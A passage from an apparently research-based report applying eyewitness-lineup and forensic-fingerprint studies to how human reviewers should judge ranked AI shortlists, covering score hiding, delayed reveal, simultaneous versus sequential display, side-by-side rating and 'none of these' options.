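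Hiding the scores is simpler, but it leaves the ranking visible. The fingerprint examiners responded to position and not to the scores of the matching prints, so hiding the scores alone might have changed little for them. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, describe a police fingerprint unit that is considering removing the score and shuffling the list together. They say more research is needed on how this would affect examiners.

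Hiding scores can also do harm, because they can be very informative. *Next Generation Identification system*, a paper on the FBI's fingerprint searches, reports that the best sign of a correct first candidate was the gap between its score and the second candidate's. When the gap was 1,200 points or more, the first candidate was correct in 99.3 percent of trials. An examiner who can't see such a gap may spend time on candidates that are almost certainly wrong, or reject one that is almost certainly right. The threshold applies only to that system, though. Before showing any score to reviewers, a designer should check how often candidates with that score are right.

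With delayed reveal, the reviewer first judges the candidates without the AI's ranking or scores and records a decision. The reviewer then sees the ranking and scores and can change the decision, but has to document the change. Stewart and Kukucka recommend this as an alternative to hiding scores permanently. They point out that it wouldn't necessarily prevent bias, but would leave a record of its influence, such as when a reviewer finds a face far more similar after seeing a score of 98. They also recommend that a second examiner check each decision without knowing the first examiner's answer.

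Some organisations already work in a similar way. The fingerprint unit that Gibb and Riemen describe requires examiners to finish analysing the crime-scene print before they see any print from the database. Otherwise an examiner might look at the clearer database print first and then "find" its features in a smudged one. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the language-learning company Duolingo in which annotators labelled sentences by what they implied about the speaker, such as age or diet. The annotators made their own judgements before anyone considered the model's. A senior expert then reviewed selected cases where the two disagreed and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The project shows that the procedure is practical for labelling text, but Gao and colleagues didn't test whether it was more accurate than showing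 the model's labels from the start.

The main drawback of delayed reveal is the extra time it takes. Reviewers have to judge the whole list without knowing where to look first, and some then have to look again. They may also defend an answer because they have already committed to it. If they change their minds, the AI's errors can mislead them as easily as they would without the delay.

An independent first judgement is useful even if the reviewer never sees the AI's view. Howard and colleagues suggest that a third party could combine the two views, and a program could do this using the head starts calculated above. The program would add 0.88 to the reviewer's strength of evidence for the AI's first choice compared with its second, and 1.23 compared with its third. Under the assumptions of the table, accuracy would reach 0.81 without the reviewer having to weigh the AI's order.

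This works only if the reviewer rates every candidate. Suppose the reviewer records only a pick, and it is the AI's third choice. That pick is still slightly more likely to be right than the AI's first choice, so the program should always accept it, and accuracy stays at 0.76. To combine human and AI judgements, a team should therefore collect a rating for each candidate, on a scale the team has checked against known answers.

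On the hardest questions in Xu and colleagues' experiment, seeing GPT-5-mini's two suggestions raised people's accuracy from 28 to 38 percent. Where the model's own answer was right, accuracy rose from 44 to 61 percent. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose from 19 to 25 percent, an increase that could be due to chance, and people still adopted one of its suggestions 61 percent of the time. Withholding the suggestions would have protected people from some bad advice but deprived them of more good advice.

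None of these studies directly compares shuffling, hiding and delayed reveal, so the choice has to depend on the reviewer's task. When the reviewer needs to get through many low-stakes cases quickly, the AI's order saves time, and relying on it does little harm if the ranking is good. If the task is to catch the AI's mistakes, a short shuffled list with hidden scores gives the reviewer a better chance of disagreeing for good reasons. For important decisions, it is worth having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, even though this takes longer.

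## Whether to show candidates together or one at a time

Police show a witness the photographs in a lineup either all at once (a simultaneous lineup) or one at a time (a sequential lineup). In a sequential lineup, the witness says yes or no to each photograph before seeing the next. In many laboratory experiments, the first yes ends the sequential lineup or is the only one that counts, but police usually go on to show the remaining photographs.

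Someone who builds an AI shortlist can show a reviewer four answers side by side, or have the reviewer judge them one at a time without knowing what comes next.

### Relative and absolute judgement

Lindsay and Wells proposed the sequential lineup, which shows the witness one face at a time, in 1985. They wanted to discourage relative judgement, in which the witness picks whoever looks most like the culprit. Relative judgement is a problem when the culprit isn't in the lineup, because one of the six faces will still look most like him. In an absolute judgement, the witness compares a single face with their memory of the culprit and decides whether it is him. A witness who hasn't yet seen the other faces has to judge more or less absolutely.

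Early results favoured showing lineup members one at a time. *Sequential Lineup Presentation* cites pooled data from 2,753 participants, in which false picks fell from 45 percent with simultaneous lineups to 20 percent with sequential ones, while correct picks fell less, from 53 to 42 percent. When experimenters made the lineup unfair, for example by giving leading instructions or dressing the suspect distinctively, false picks rose from 45 to 66 percent in simultaneous lineups but only from 20 to 26 percent in sequential ones.

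In *Seventy-two tests of the sequential lineup superiority effect*, Steblay, Dysart and Wells (2011) combined the research. Of the 72 tests, 27 used the full design, which compares simultaneous and sequential lineups with and without the culprit. In those 27, sequential lineups reduced correct identifications by 8 percentage points and errors in culprit-absent lineups by 22. Supporters concluded that the sequential format was better, and up to 30 percent of the US police agencies that use photo lineups adopted it.

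### Same memory, different error rates

The conclusion relied on the diagnosticity ratio, the rate of culprit picks divided by the rate of innocent-suspect picks. In *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory* (2012), Mickes, Flowe and Wixted argued that this ratio can't show which format is better. Using average rates from the meta-analysis, they calculated a ratio of 0.52/0.28, or 1.86, for simultaneous lineups and 0.44/0.15, or 2.93, for sequential ones. The higher ratio could reflect better discrimination or just a stricter criterion among witnesses for making a pick.

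The next table shows how a stricter criterion alone can produce this pattern. Two groups of witnesses see the same six-person simultaneous lineups, and both have a d′ of 2, but one group has a stricter criterion. The figures come from the independent-observations model used in earlier sections.

| | Criterion of 1 | Criterion of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit present: picks the culprit | 73% | 64% |
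| Culprit absent: picks the innocent suspect | 11% | 6% |
| Culprit absent: picks anyone | 65% | 34% |
| Diagnosticity ratio | 6.8 | 11.3 |

The stricter group picks the culprit 9 percentage points less often and picks someone from a culprit-absent lineup 31 points less often. Its diagnosticity ratio is much higher, but it is no better at telling the culprit from anyone else.

To separate the two explanations, Mickes and colleagues compared the formats with ROC curves. Participants watched a video of a man stealing a laptop from an office and then saw one lineup. In the sequential condition they saw every face, but were told that only their first yes would count. The researchers measured the area under the part of each curve that lineups can produce. A larger area means better discrimination.

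Among 598 students, the area under the curve was 0.13 for simultaneous lineups and 0.09 for sequential ones, a statistically significant difference. Among 631 people online, the areas were 0.22 and 0.20, a difference that could be due to chance. A third experiment, with 556 people, used deliberately unfair lineups, because earlier work suggested that the sequential format might help most there. The innocent suspect's picture was a photograph of the thief edited to change his hair, skin tone, nose and face shape. The curves for the two formats were nearly the same, with no sign of a sequential advantage.

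Mickes and colleagues used their online results to show how the ratio can mislead. If witnesses at simultaneous lineups had picked someone whenever they were at least 10 percent confident, they would have picked 53 percent of guilty suspects and 9.8 percent of innocent ones, a ratio of 5.4. If witnesses at sequential lineups had picked someone only when they were at least 60 percent confident, the rates would have been 36 and 5.6 percent, a ratio of 6.4, which makes the sequential format look better. But if police had counted only simultaneous picks made with at least 70 percent confidence, the rates would have been 43 and 5.7 percent. The simultaneous format would then have identified 7 percentage points more of the guilty suspects than the sequential one, with almost the same rate of false picks.

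Later ROC studies have found either that simultaneous lineups do better than sequential ones or that the two do equally well, according to *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data*. Wixted and Mickes report that every significant difference so far has favoured simultaneous lineups.

### What the first-yes rule does to the curve

A higher ROC curve for one lineup format doesn't prove that witnesses remember better with it. In a one-at-a-time lineup where only the first yes counts, a filler who happens to meet the witness's criterion for saying yes can end the test before the culprit appears.

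The effect can be large. If the two groups in the table see the faces one at a time in random order and only the first yes counts, the group with the looser criterion still picks someone from 65 percent of culprit-absent lineups, and the stricter group from 34 percent. But correct picks fall from 73 to 57 percent in the looser group and from 64 to 59 percent in the stricter one. Memory and criterion are unchanged, so the whole loss comes from counting the first yes. The looser group now finds fewer culprits than the stricter one because it more often says yes to someone else before reaching the culprit.

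The difference between the formats is much smaller in models that allow for this rule. Across 36 comparisons with 10,913 participants, the estimated advantage of simultaneous lineups averaged only 0.09 in d′. *ROC analysis of lineups obscures information*, a critique of the ROC method, reports that Wixted and Mickes have conceded that the method doesn't measure underlying discriminability. Police can still use ROC curves to choose between procedures, whatever causes the difference.

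The rule can't explain every result. The large online experiment by Ayala and colleagues, described in the first section, had no such rule. Participants in the sequential condition saw all six faces and could choose the best one even after saying yes to an earlier face, but they still did slightly worse.

| Format | Culprit present: picked culprit / filler / nobody | Culprit absent: picked anyone / nobody |
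|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 64% / 15% / 20% | 40% / 60% |
| Sequential | 56% / 19% / 25% | 42% / 58% |

Wixted and Mickes estimate a d′ of 1.96 for the simultaneous format and 1.69 for the sequential one. A person choosing between one right and one wrong candidate would be correct about 92 percent of the time with the first value and 88 percent with the second. Witnesses in the sequential format were no more cautious than those in the simultaneous one, so the stricter criterion in older studies may depend on how the experimenters ran the procedure.

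Diagnostic feature detection, the theory that comparing faces helps people discount the features they share, predicts this kind of advantage. Another possible cause is having to remember earlier faces while looking at later ones. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Real witnesses in Houston and elsewhere

Laboratory witnesses know that nobody will go to prison because of their answer, so in 2013 the robbery division of the Houston Police Department tried showing faces together and one at a time in real investigations. *Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups* (Wixted, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) analyses the results. Its main analysis covers lineups in which the suspect was a stranger to the witness and the officer running the lineup didn't know who the suspect was. Whichever format was used, the witness saw every face.

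| Format | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous (187 lineups) | 68 (36%) | 48 (26%) | 71 (38%) |
| Sequential (161 lineups) | 46 (29%) | 56 (35%) | 59 (37%) |

Nobody knows which suspects were guilty, so these counts don't measure accuracy directly. One way to estimate accuracy is to assume that witnesses either recognise the culprit or guess at random.

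1. In a fair lineup with one suspect and five fillers, guesses land on a filler five times as often as on the suspect. The 48 filler picks in simultaneous lineups therefore imply about 48/5, or 9.6, lucky guesses.
2. Subtracting these from the 68 suspect picks leaves about 58 cases of real recognition.
3. If half of the 187 lineups contained the culprit, witnesses recognised him in 58.4/93.5, or 62 percent, of them.

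The same steps give 43 percent for sequential lineups. Changing the assumed share of guilty suspects changes both percentages but not their ratio, as long as the share is the same for both formats.

A signal detection model that also uses the witnesses' confidence gives a d′ of 2.93 for simultaneous lineups and 2.03 for sequential ones, with the same criterion for both. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.025), but it comes from only 348 witnesses and depends on the model's assumptions. Wixted and colleagues conclude only that any difference "likely favors the simultaneous procedure".

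Their model assumes that innocent suspects don't stand out. To check this, they gave 49 people only the witnesses' descriptions and asked them to find the suspect in a sample of 30 lineups. These people picked the suspect 18 percent of the time, close to the 17 percent expected by chance. Critics replied that an innocent suspect could still have had an unfair resemblance to the culprit, for instance if police had found him because he looked like a published photograph. In their 2025 review, Wixted and Mickes found that adding such a bias to the model didn't improve its fit.

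They also tested the method on data where the answer was known, by fitting the model to the data from Ayala and colleagues without the information about which lineups contained the culprit. The model estimated that 45 percent of simultaneous lineups and 60 percent of sequential ones contained the culprit, when the true figures were 50 and 61 percent. The estimated d′ was still higher for simultaneous lineups (2.15) than for sequential ones (1.72). This makes the Houston estimates more believable, although laboratory lineups lack most of the biases that critics worry about.

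By contrast, *Double blind photo lineups using actual eyewitnesses* reports another field experiment, which supports showing photos one at a time. Researchers randomly assigned 494 witnesses in four police jurisdictions to simultaneous or sequential lineups. Witnesses picked the suspect about equally often in both formats, in 25 percent of lineups overall, but they picked a filler in 18 percent of simultaneous lineups and 11 percent of sequential ones.

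In both field studies, 41 percent of all picks from simultaneous lineups were fillers. For sequential lineups, the figure was 32 percent in the four jurisdictions but 55 percent in Houston. Witnesses in the four-jurisdiction study could say they were not sure, and among those who picked nobody, sequential witnesses gave this answer more often than simultaneous ones did. Some witnesses may have given it instead of making a weak pick, but it is hard to know whether this explains a gap this large.

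### Which errors matter

Supporters of the sequential lineup can defend it even if it doesn't make witnesses better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. Wells (2014), in *Eyewitness Identification*, accepts that its higher diagnosticity ratio comes from a stricter criterion. He argues that the law may need a stricter criterion, because identifying an innocent person is a worse error than failing to identify a guilty one, and records from real cases suggest that witnesses choose too readily.

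How much strictness is worth depends on how often the culprit is absent. In the table of two criteria, the stricter one loses 8.7 culprits in every 100 lineups that contain one and spares 5.1 innocent suspects in every 100 that don't. The stricter criterion is better if a false identification is at least this many times as bad as a miss:

| Share of suspects who are innocent | Where the figure comes from | Break-even cost of a false identification |
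|---|---|---|
| 10% | Upper estimate by experienced police officers | 15 times a miss |
| 50% | Usual laboratory design | 1.7 times a miss |
| 65% | Model's estimate for Houston | 0.9 times a miss |

If the Houston estimate is right, the stricter criterion is better even for someone who considers the two errors equally bad, but if the officers' estimate is right, it is better only for someone who considers false identifications much worse. Mickes and colleagues cite the officers' estimate as an example of how uncertain the base rate was in 2012.

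Wells's argument supports caution more than it supports the sequential format. In *Policy Regarding the Sequential Lineup Is Not Informed by Probative Value*, Wixted, Gronlund and Mickes (2014) reply that police can make a simultaneous lineup just as cautious by requiring stronger evidence, without making it any worse at distinguishing guilty suspects from innocent ones. Police could tell witnesses to pick someone only if they are sure, or disregard picks made with low confidence.

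Both sides now accept that a stricter criterion alone can raise the diagnosticity ratio. They still disagree about whether simultaneous lineups have a small advantage or none, and about how much police should learn from filler picks and rejections, which ROC curves of suspect picks leave out. Neither position gives the designer of an AI shortlist a reason to show candidates one at a time. If reviewers accept too many bad answers, the designer can tell them to be stricter and still show the candidates together.

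### Rating AI outputs side by side or separately

People who evaluate AI-written text face a similar choice. In a comparative rating, the rater sees two or more outputs and says which is best, as with preference labels. In a separate rating, the rater gives each output its own score, for example from 1 to 7, and a program later compares the scores.

Showing candidates together means something slightly different for text than for faces, because people read two 500-word answers one after the other even when they appear side by side. Readers can still go back and compare the answers before deciding. The sequential lineups of Ayala and colleagues, where witnesses could wait until they had seen every face, are therefore a closer parallel than lineups in which the first yes is final.

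When raters differ in strictness, having one person compare two answers is more accurate than having a different person score each. Suppose one answer is better than the other by 1 unit, the random error in each rater's impression of an answer has a standard deviation of 1, and raters' strictness also has a standard deviation of 1. If a different person scores each answer, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 + 1)), or 2, so the better answer gets the higher score Φ(1/2), or 69 percent, of the time. If one person compares both answers, strictness cancels out and the standard deviation falls to √2, so that person prefers the better answer 76 percent of the time.

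When raters score answers one at a time, a team can remove stable differences in strictness by having the same people score every answer and subtracting each person's average. This doesn't correct for changes in a rater's mood or standards during a session. Separate scores also produce ties when the scale is coarse, because a rater may give two answers a 5 out of 7 even when they could easily say which is better.

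In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings of AI responses one at a time and rankings of the same responses in pairs. The preferences implied by the two methods disagreed about 60 percent of the time, for both human and AI annotators. Human annotators gave denser responses higher separate scores but favoured accuracy when they compared pairs. This suggests that a rater who sees one response alone judges it more by how much it seems to contain, while seeing a second response makes errors easier to notice. The disagreement rate doesn't show which method is right, and it is higher than the rate of outright reversals because it includes cases where only one method gave a tie.

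The evaluation method also affected which AI models seemed best. Models trained on rankings did better than models trained on ratings when the evaluators used rankings, but not when they used ratings. A team that trains and tests with the same method may therefore overestimate its progress, because part of the gain could come from fitting that method's quirks.

Showing answers together could either increase or reduce raters' bias toward longer ones. A hurried rater who sees a 300-word answer beside a 120-word one may choose the longer one because it looks more thorough. But a long answer can also impress a rater who sees it alone, with no shorter answer to show that the extra words were unnecessary. A team can measure the effect on its own raters by padding half of the answers with true but useless sentences. If padding raises an answer's chance of winning a side-by-side comparison from 50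 to 60 percent, but raises its chance of getting the higher score only to 53 percent when answers are scored separately, comparison is more sensitive to length in that task.

Comparison can also favor an answer that is only the best of a bad set, the weakness that worried Lindsay and Wells. If answer A has one false claim and answer B has three, A wins, and the record of that comparison looks the same as if a flawless answer had beaten a decent one. Anyone who needs to know whether an answer is fit to use has to ask for that judgment separately.

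The number of judgements also matters for longer lists. Scoring ten answers takes ten judgements, while comparing every pair takes 45. Scoring four answers takes four judgements and comparing every pair takes six, so the extra work is small for a typical shortlist.

When a reviewer has to pick one answer from a short list, the evidence favours showing the answers together and then asking the reviewer whether the chosen one meets a fixed standard. The lineup research only modestly supports showing them together, since the measured advantage ranges from almost nothing to a few percentage points. Separate scores are more useful when a team has to track quality over months or compare answers to different questions, because a side-by-side display can't do either.

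### Standards that drift during a sequence

When people judge items one after another, the items they have already seen can change the standard they apply to the next. A good answer may look poor after an excellent one, or excellent after a run of bad ones. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. The opposite, assimilation, happens when a rater gives an item a score too close to the previous item's score.

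Signal detection theory models a contrast effect as a shift in the reviewer's criterion. For example, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 might normally use a criterion of 1, but raise it to 1.5 after a strong answer and lower it to 0.5 after a weak one.

| Previous answer | Accepts a right answer | Accepts a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 93% | 31% |
| Average | 84% | 16% |
| Strong | 69% | 7% |

A right answer's chance of acceptance varies by 24 points depending on what came before it, even though the reviewer's ability to tell right from wrong stays the same. If the AI always shows its best candidate first, the chance of acceptance will drop most for the answers just after it. A reviewer may also be reluctant to accept early candidates, in case a better one is coming, and then accept weaker ones near the end. The four-jurisdiction field experiment guarded against this by not telling witnesses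 how many photographs they would see.

That experiment found no effect of a face's position in either format. When Mickes and colleagues excluded sequential lineups in which the culprit came first from their laboratory data, their curves barely changed. These results make it less likely that people's standard drifts steadily from the first face to the last. They provide little evidence about contrast effects, because if the standard rises after strong faces and falls after weak ones, those changes can average out over many lineups in random order. To detect contrast effects, researchers would have to compare how people judge the same face after seeing different faces.

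A team that uses separate ratings can make that comparison with its own data by giving each rater the answers in a different random order. It can then estimate the contrast effect by taking an answer's average score when it follows strong answers and subtracting its average score when it follows weak ones.

Reference answers can reduce the drift itself. Raters study a few of these answers, with agreed scores, before they start, and the team mixes some back in, unmarked, every twenty items or so. If a rater gives the same reference answer a 5 in the morning and a 3 in the afternoon, the team knows that the rater's standard has shifted and roughly how far. For a shortlist of three or four answers, it is simpler to let the reviewer change earlier scores before submitting any.

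## What to do when no candidate is right

A reviewer who compares four answers side by side can usually find the best one, but sometimes all four are wrong. The reviewer should then reject the whole list, which people often fail to do. In Stewart and Kukucka's face-recognition experiment, 74 percent of people picked one of three faces although all three men were innocent.

### Passport officers and lists without a match

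Passport offices look for fraud by comparing each applicant's photograph with those of existing passport holders. If the same face appears under another name, the applicant may be seeking a second identity. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on this task with real Australian passport photographs. For each applicant, face-search software found the eight most similar faces in a database of more than a million. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. They also shuffled the faces so that position gave no clue to the match.

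In the first experiment, 36 students judged 300 lists each, without feedback. They were right on 45.1 percent of the lists for adult applicants, whose earlier photographs were almost ten years old on average, and on 39.0 percent of those for children. Someone who rejected every list would have scored 50 percent without identifying any applicants. Overall accuracy is therefore of little use unless it is broken down into hits, correct rejections, wrong picks and misses, in which a person rejects a list that contains the applicant.

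A second experiment gave 48 untrained people and two groups of passport staff 18 seconds per list. The untrained people were right on 47.6 percent of lists. The 24 reviewers, who check such lists in their daily work, scored 48.1 percent, and seven specially trained facial examiners scored 69.1 percent. The examiners were better at recognising that two similar faces belonged to different people. When the applicant was on the list, they chose the right face about 18 percentage points more often than the others and a wrong face about 20 points less often, but were about as likely to say that the applicant was absent. When the applicant was not on the list, they correctly rejected every face about 25 points more often.

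Years of employment had no relation to accuracy in either group of staff, so experience alone didn't produce this skill. Training may have produced it, but with only seven examiners, the experiment can't rule out that people who were good at the task had chosen to stay in the job. Individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent, so White and colleagues recommend testing people before giving them this work.

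Matches are far rarer in real passport checks than in the experiment. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. At the reviewers' usual rate of 60 lists a day, an officer would see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days. Suppose an officer about as accurate as the examiners finds half of the listed matches and wrongly picks someone from a tenth of the other lists. Among 40,000 applications, 100 are fraudulent, and the software lists the match for 90 of those. The officer catches 45 and wrongly flags about 3,990 honest applicants. An officer who becomes stricter to avoid this will miss more fraud. Laboratory studies of identity checks have also found that people are worse at detecting mismatches when they are rare.

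White and colleagues used an old program, Cognitec DBScan 4.1, which listed the right face in its top eight about 90 percent of the time in a 2014 NIST benchmark. They suggest halving benchmark scores to estimate the accuracy of the software and the officer together. This is only a rough guide, because their participants' scores include correct rejections as well as hits, and the chance of finding a listed match depends only on hits. A newer algorithm would probably list the right face more often, but it may also find more convincing lookalikes. White and colleagues think the size of their database already made the wrong faces harder to reject than those in earlier experiments.

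### What a "none of these" option and a warning do

A reviewer who must pick a candidate takes the strongest one, however weak it is. A "none of these" option lets the reviewer set a criterion for how strong a candidate must be to be accepted, and a warning that the right candidate may be missing leads the reviewer to set a stricter one. The table shows the expected results for reviewer A from earlier sections, who has a discriminability (d′) of 2, on 1,000 lists of three candidates, 900 of which contain a right answer.

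| Instructions | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | List rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must pick one | 779 | 221 | 0 |
| May reject (criterion of 1) | 711 | 128 | 161 |
| May reject, with a warning (criterion of 1.5) | 603 | 74 | 323 |

With the option to reject the list, people accept 68 fewer right answers and 93 fewer wrong ones. If a rejected list counts as zero, the option is worth having when accepting a wrong answer does at least 0.73 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. Adding the warning reduces right answers by another 108 and wrong ones by another 54, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least twice as much harm as a right one does good. These values depend heavily on coverage, the share of lists that contain a right answer. If coverage were only half, the option to reject would reduce right answers by 38 and wrong ones by 316.

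Malpass and Devine tested the option and the warning together in 1981. They staged an act of vandalism in front of students and later showed each of 100 students a live lineup of five people. Some students read instructions implying that the vandal was there, and their form had no obvious way to reject the lineup. The others read that he might be absent, and they could circle a zero to reject the lineup. The table gives their results and those of a later experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, using counts from *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model*. The last two rows are averages from Steblay's 2013 meta-analysis of 16 experiments with about 3,200 people, as reported in *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*.

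| Evidence | Warning | Culprit present: picked culprit / wrong person | Culprit absent: picked anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpass and Devine | No | 75% / 25% | 77% |
| | Yes | 83% / 0% | 33% |
| Lampinen and colleagues | No | 41% / 53% | 91% |
| | Yes | 36% / 51% | 70% |
| Meta-analysis | No | 59% / 26% | 70% |
| | Yes | 54% / 15% | 43% |

In the averages Clark gives in *Costs and Benefits of Eyewitness Identification Reform*, warning witnesses that the culprit might not be in the lineup reduced picks of the culprit from 59 to 50 percent and picks of an innocent suspect from 15 to 9 percent. Witnesses became more cautious but no better at recognising the culprit: d′, which measures how well they distinguish the culprit from an innocent suspect, was 1.40 without the warning and 1.38 with it. Correct picks didn't fall in Malpass and Devine's experiment, but Gronlund, Mickes and colleagues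 (2015), in *Conducting an Eyewitness Lineup*, describe that result as unrepresentative of the research that followed.

Supporters of the warning dispute whether every correct pick it prevents should count against it. *Eyewitness Identification Reforms* argues that a witness who picks the culprit only because the procedure was suggestive has not made a legitimate identification, so losing that pick shouldn't count against the reform. This makes sense for the police, who need evidence of what the witness remembers. Someone who only wants the best answer from an AI does lose something when the warning prevents a lucky guess. But if a reviewer's approval is meant to certify that a patch is safe, approval based on a guess is as misleading as a witness's guess.

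The warning looks more attractive for an AI list than for a lineup, because some of the wrong picks it prevents are ones that the police would discard in a lineup. If the averages from the meta-analysis applied to 100 AI lists with a coverage of 0.90, the reviewer would lose 4.5 right picks and avoid 12.6 wrong ones. With Clark's larger estimate, the loss would be 8.1 right picks. The witnesses made many more wrong picks than reviewer A does, so the warning had more errors to prevent in their case.

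People often fail to recognise that every candidate is wrong, even when they can choose none and have been warned that the right one may be missing. Gronlund and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Wells in which 54 percent of people picked the culprit from a six-person lineup and 21 percent picked nobody. Other people saw the same lineup with the culprit removed. If everyone who would have picked him had rejected the lineup instead, 75 percent would have rejected it, but only 32 percent did. Most of those who would have picked him chose the next-best face. Wells took this as a sign of relative judgement, in which witnesses compare the faces and pick the closest match. Gronlund and colleagues point out that witnesses who required a fixed level of resemblance would do much the same, because the next-best face often meets that requirement too, and they would pick it once the culprit was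 gone.

A stronger warning can reduce guessing further. *Experimental validation of a multinomial processing tree model* found that people guessed much less when told that the culprit was unlikely to be present than when told that he was likely to be. The instructions had no significant effect on how often they detected him. *On the possible advantages of combining small lineups with instructions* (Therre, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compared three-person lineups that came with the "unlikely" warning to six-person lineups that came with a neutral one. In two experiments, people picked the culprit more often from the smaller lineups and picked an innocent suspect about equally often from both.

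This combination would help an AI list even more. In a fair lineup without the culprit, an innocent suspect receives a third of the picks if there are three faces but only a sixth if there are six. So if people picked the innocent suspect equally often from both sizes, they made about half as many wrong picks in total from the smaller lineups. But a designer shouldn't tell reviewers that a right answer is unlikely unless that's true. Reviewers will soon notice, and a measured figure such as "about one list in ten contains no right answer" is more useful.

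Rejecting the whole list also has to feel acceptable. Fitzgerald, Rubínová and Juncu, in *Eyewitness Identification Around the World*, found that the lineup guidelines of only 11 of 54 countries included a warning that the culprit may not be present. England adopted the warning in 1978, after the former judge Lord Devlin argued in a report that witnesses who picked nobody should not be left feeling that they had failed in their duty. Reviewers of AI answers may feel a similar pressure to choose if they have a quota, or if they must write the answer themselves when they reject a list.

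### An experiment in which free choice did worse

If people misuse the option to choose an answer outside the shortlist, a designer might do better to remove it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested this in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) with 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 labels to distorted photographs. Each photograph belonged to one of 16 categories, such as bear, truck or oven. The classifier that built the shortlists was right 84.8 percent of the time by itself, and people without help were right 76.0 percent of the time.

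In the strict version, people had to choose a label from the classifier's prediction set. The lenient version added an "Other" option that let them choose any of the remaining categories. People were more accurate with the strict version at every coverage level a designer would seriously consider.

The strict version was more accurate. By the accuracy identity from the first section, this means that people using the lenient version lost more correct answers by going outside lists that contained the right label than they gained by going outside lists that didn't.

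Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez support this explanation with a count from the lenient version. People chose a wrong label when the list contained the right one more often than they chose the right label when the list left it out. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between the versions, because some of those errors were wrong labels chosen from the list, which can also happen in the strict version.

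People were also more accurate with smaller sets, as long as the set contained the right label. This held for the more difficult photographs and for both stronger and weaker participants. On the easiest photographs, people were nearly always right regardless of set size.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used this pattern to find the best coverage level with few trials. They assumed that someone who picks the right label from a long list would also pick it from a shorter list that still contained it, and that someone who misses it in a short list would also miss it in a longer one. This let them infer from one answer what would have happened at many other coverage levels. With 120 possible levels, they need about seven answers to update the estimate for every level, while an ordinary search would need 120. Nobody can check the assumption for an individual choice, because a person can't see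 the same photograph for the first time twice, with a different list each time. But people were more accurate with the levels found this way than with those from an earlier method that assumed the sharing rule.

The strict version suits this task unusually well. The classifier was more accurate than the people, the 16 categories included every possible answer, and the designer could raise coverage by lengthening the list. These conditions may not hold for AI-written code. If all four patches a model produces are broken, a reviewer who must accept one will accept a broken patch. The experiment also used only one set of photographs and did not test specialists, who may be better at knowing when to choose an answer outside the list.

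### Working out whether an exit helps

Whether people should be free to choose an answer outside the list depends on coverage (C), the rescue rate from the first section (r) and the spoiling rate (s). The spoiling rate is the share of lists containing the right answer where the chooser would have picked it if limited to the list, but instead goes outside the list and gets the case wrong.

The exit gains (1 − C) × r and loses C × s, so it raises accuracy when

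**C < r / (r + s)**

The rescue rate, r, depends on how often the chooser recognises a bad list and how often they then give the right label. Suppose an annotator recognises half of the bad lists and labels 60 percent of those items correctly, so r is 0.30. Suppose they also lose the right label on 4 percent of the good lists by rejecting them. The option to reject a list then improves accuracy when coverage, the share of lists that contain the right label, is below 0.30/(0.30 + 0.04), or about 0.88.

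| Coverage | Rescued per 100 cases | Spoiled per 100 cases | Effect of the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 3.8 | Lowers accuracy by 2.3 points |
| 0.70 | 9.0 | 2.8 | Raises accuracy by 6.2 points |

If the annotator recognises only a tenth of the bad lists, r falls to 0.06 and the option to leave the list helps only when coverage is below 0.60. Even at a coverage of 0.70, it would lower accuracy by one point.

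The exit helps more if the annotator passes rejected lists to a senior colleague who sees all the possible labels and is right 90 percent of the time. The rescue rate then rises to 0.45, and the spoiling rate drops to 0.004 because the colleague corrects most of the annotator's mistaken rejections. With these rates, the exit helps at any coverage below 0.99, and the main drawback is the time it takes the colleague.

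For code, it helps to run a test suite on every candidate before review. If every patch fails, the reviewer knows the list is bad without judging it by eye, and if one passes, the reviewer has less reason to look beyond the list. But if the tests miss the bug, incorrect patches will pass and make the list look better than it is.

### Every candidate on an AI list is a suspect

Picking a filler from a police lineup is a common but harmless error. Therre and colleagues cite a study of 1,039 real lineups in which about 40 percent of identifications were of fillers.

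An experiment by Wetmore and colleagues, with data reported in *The impact of fillers on lineup performance*, shows how much fillers protect an innocent suspect. When participants saw an innocent suspect alone, 41.3 percent identified him. In a six-person lineup without the culprit, 19.6 percent picked the innocent suspect, 42.1 percent picked a filler and the rest picked nobody. The lineup therefore roughly halved the rate of the errors usually considered dangerous.

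If all six people had been suspects, every pick would have been a dangerous error, and the error rate would have been 61.7 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for a single face. Every pick from an AI shortlist is dangerous in the same way when no candidate is right, because whatever the reviewer picks becomes the label, the merged patch or the published answer.

A longer list can still help when it includes the right candidate. In the same experiment, participants identified the culprit 73.3 percent of the time when he appeared in a lineup and 59.3 percent of the time when they saw him alone.

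### Whether fillers improve judgement or only absorb errors

Psychologists disagree about why lineups work better than single faces, and the reason determines whether an AI list can have the same benefit. Wells, Smalarz and Smith argue that fillers, the lineup members known to be innocent, help mainly by drawing mistaken picks away from an innocent suspect. They draw far fewer picks away from a guilty suspect, because he usually matches the witness's memory better than they do. Wetmore and colleagues argue instead that seeing several faces helps witnesses distinguish the guilty from the innocent.

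*The impact of fillers on lineup performance* tested the absorption theory with a computer model called WITNESS. The model represents a face as 100 numbers and a memory as an imperfect copy of them. It compares each lineup member with the memory and picks the best match if that match is close enough. In this model, comparing lineup members cannot improve judgement, so any benefit from fillers must come from absorption.

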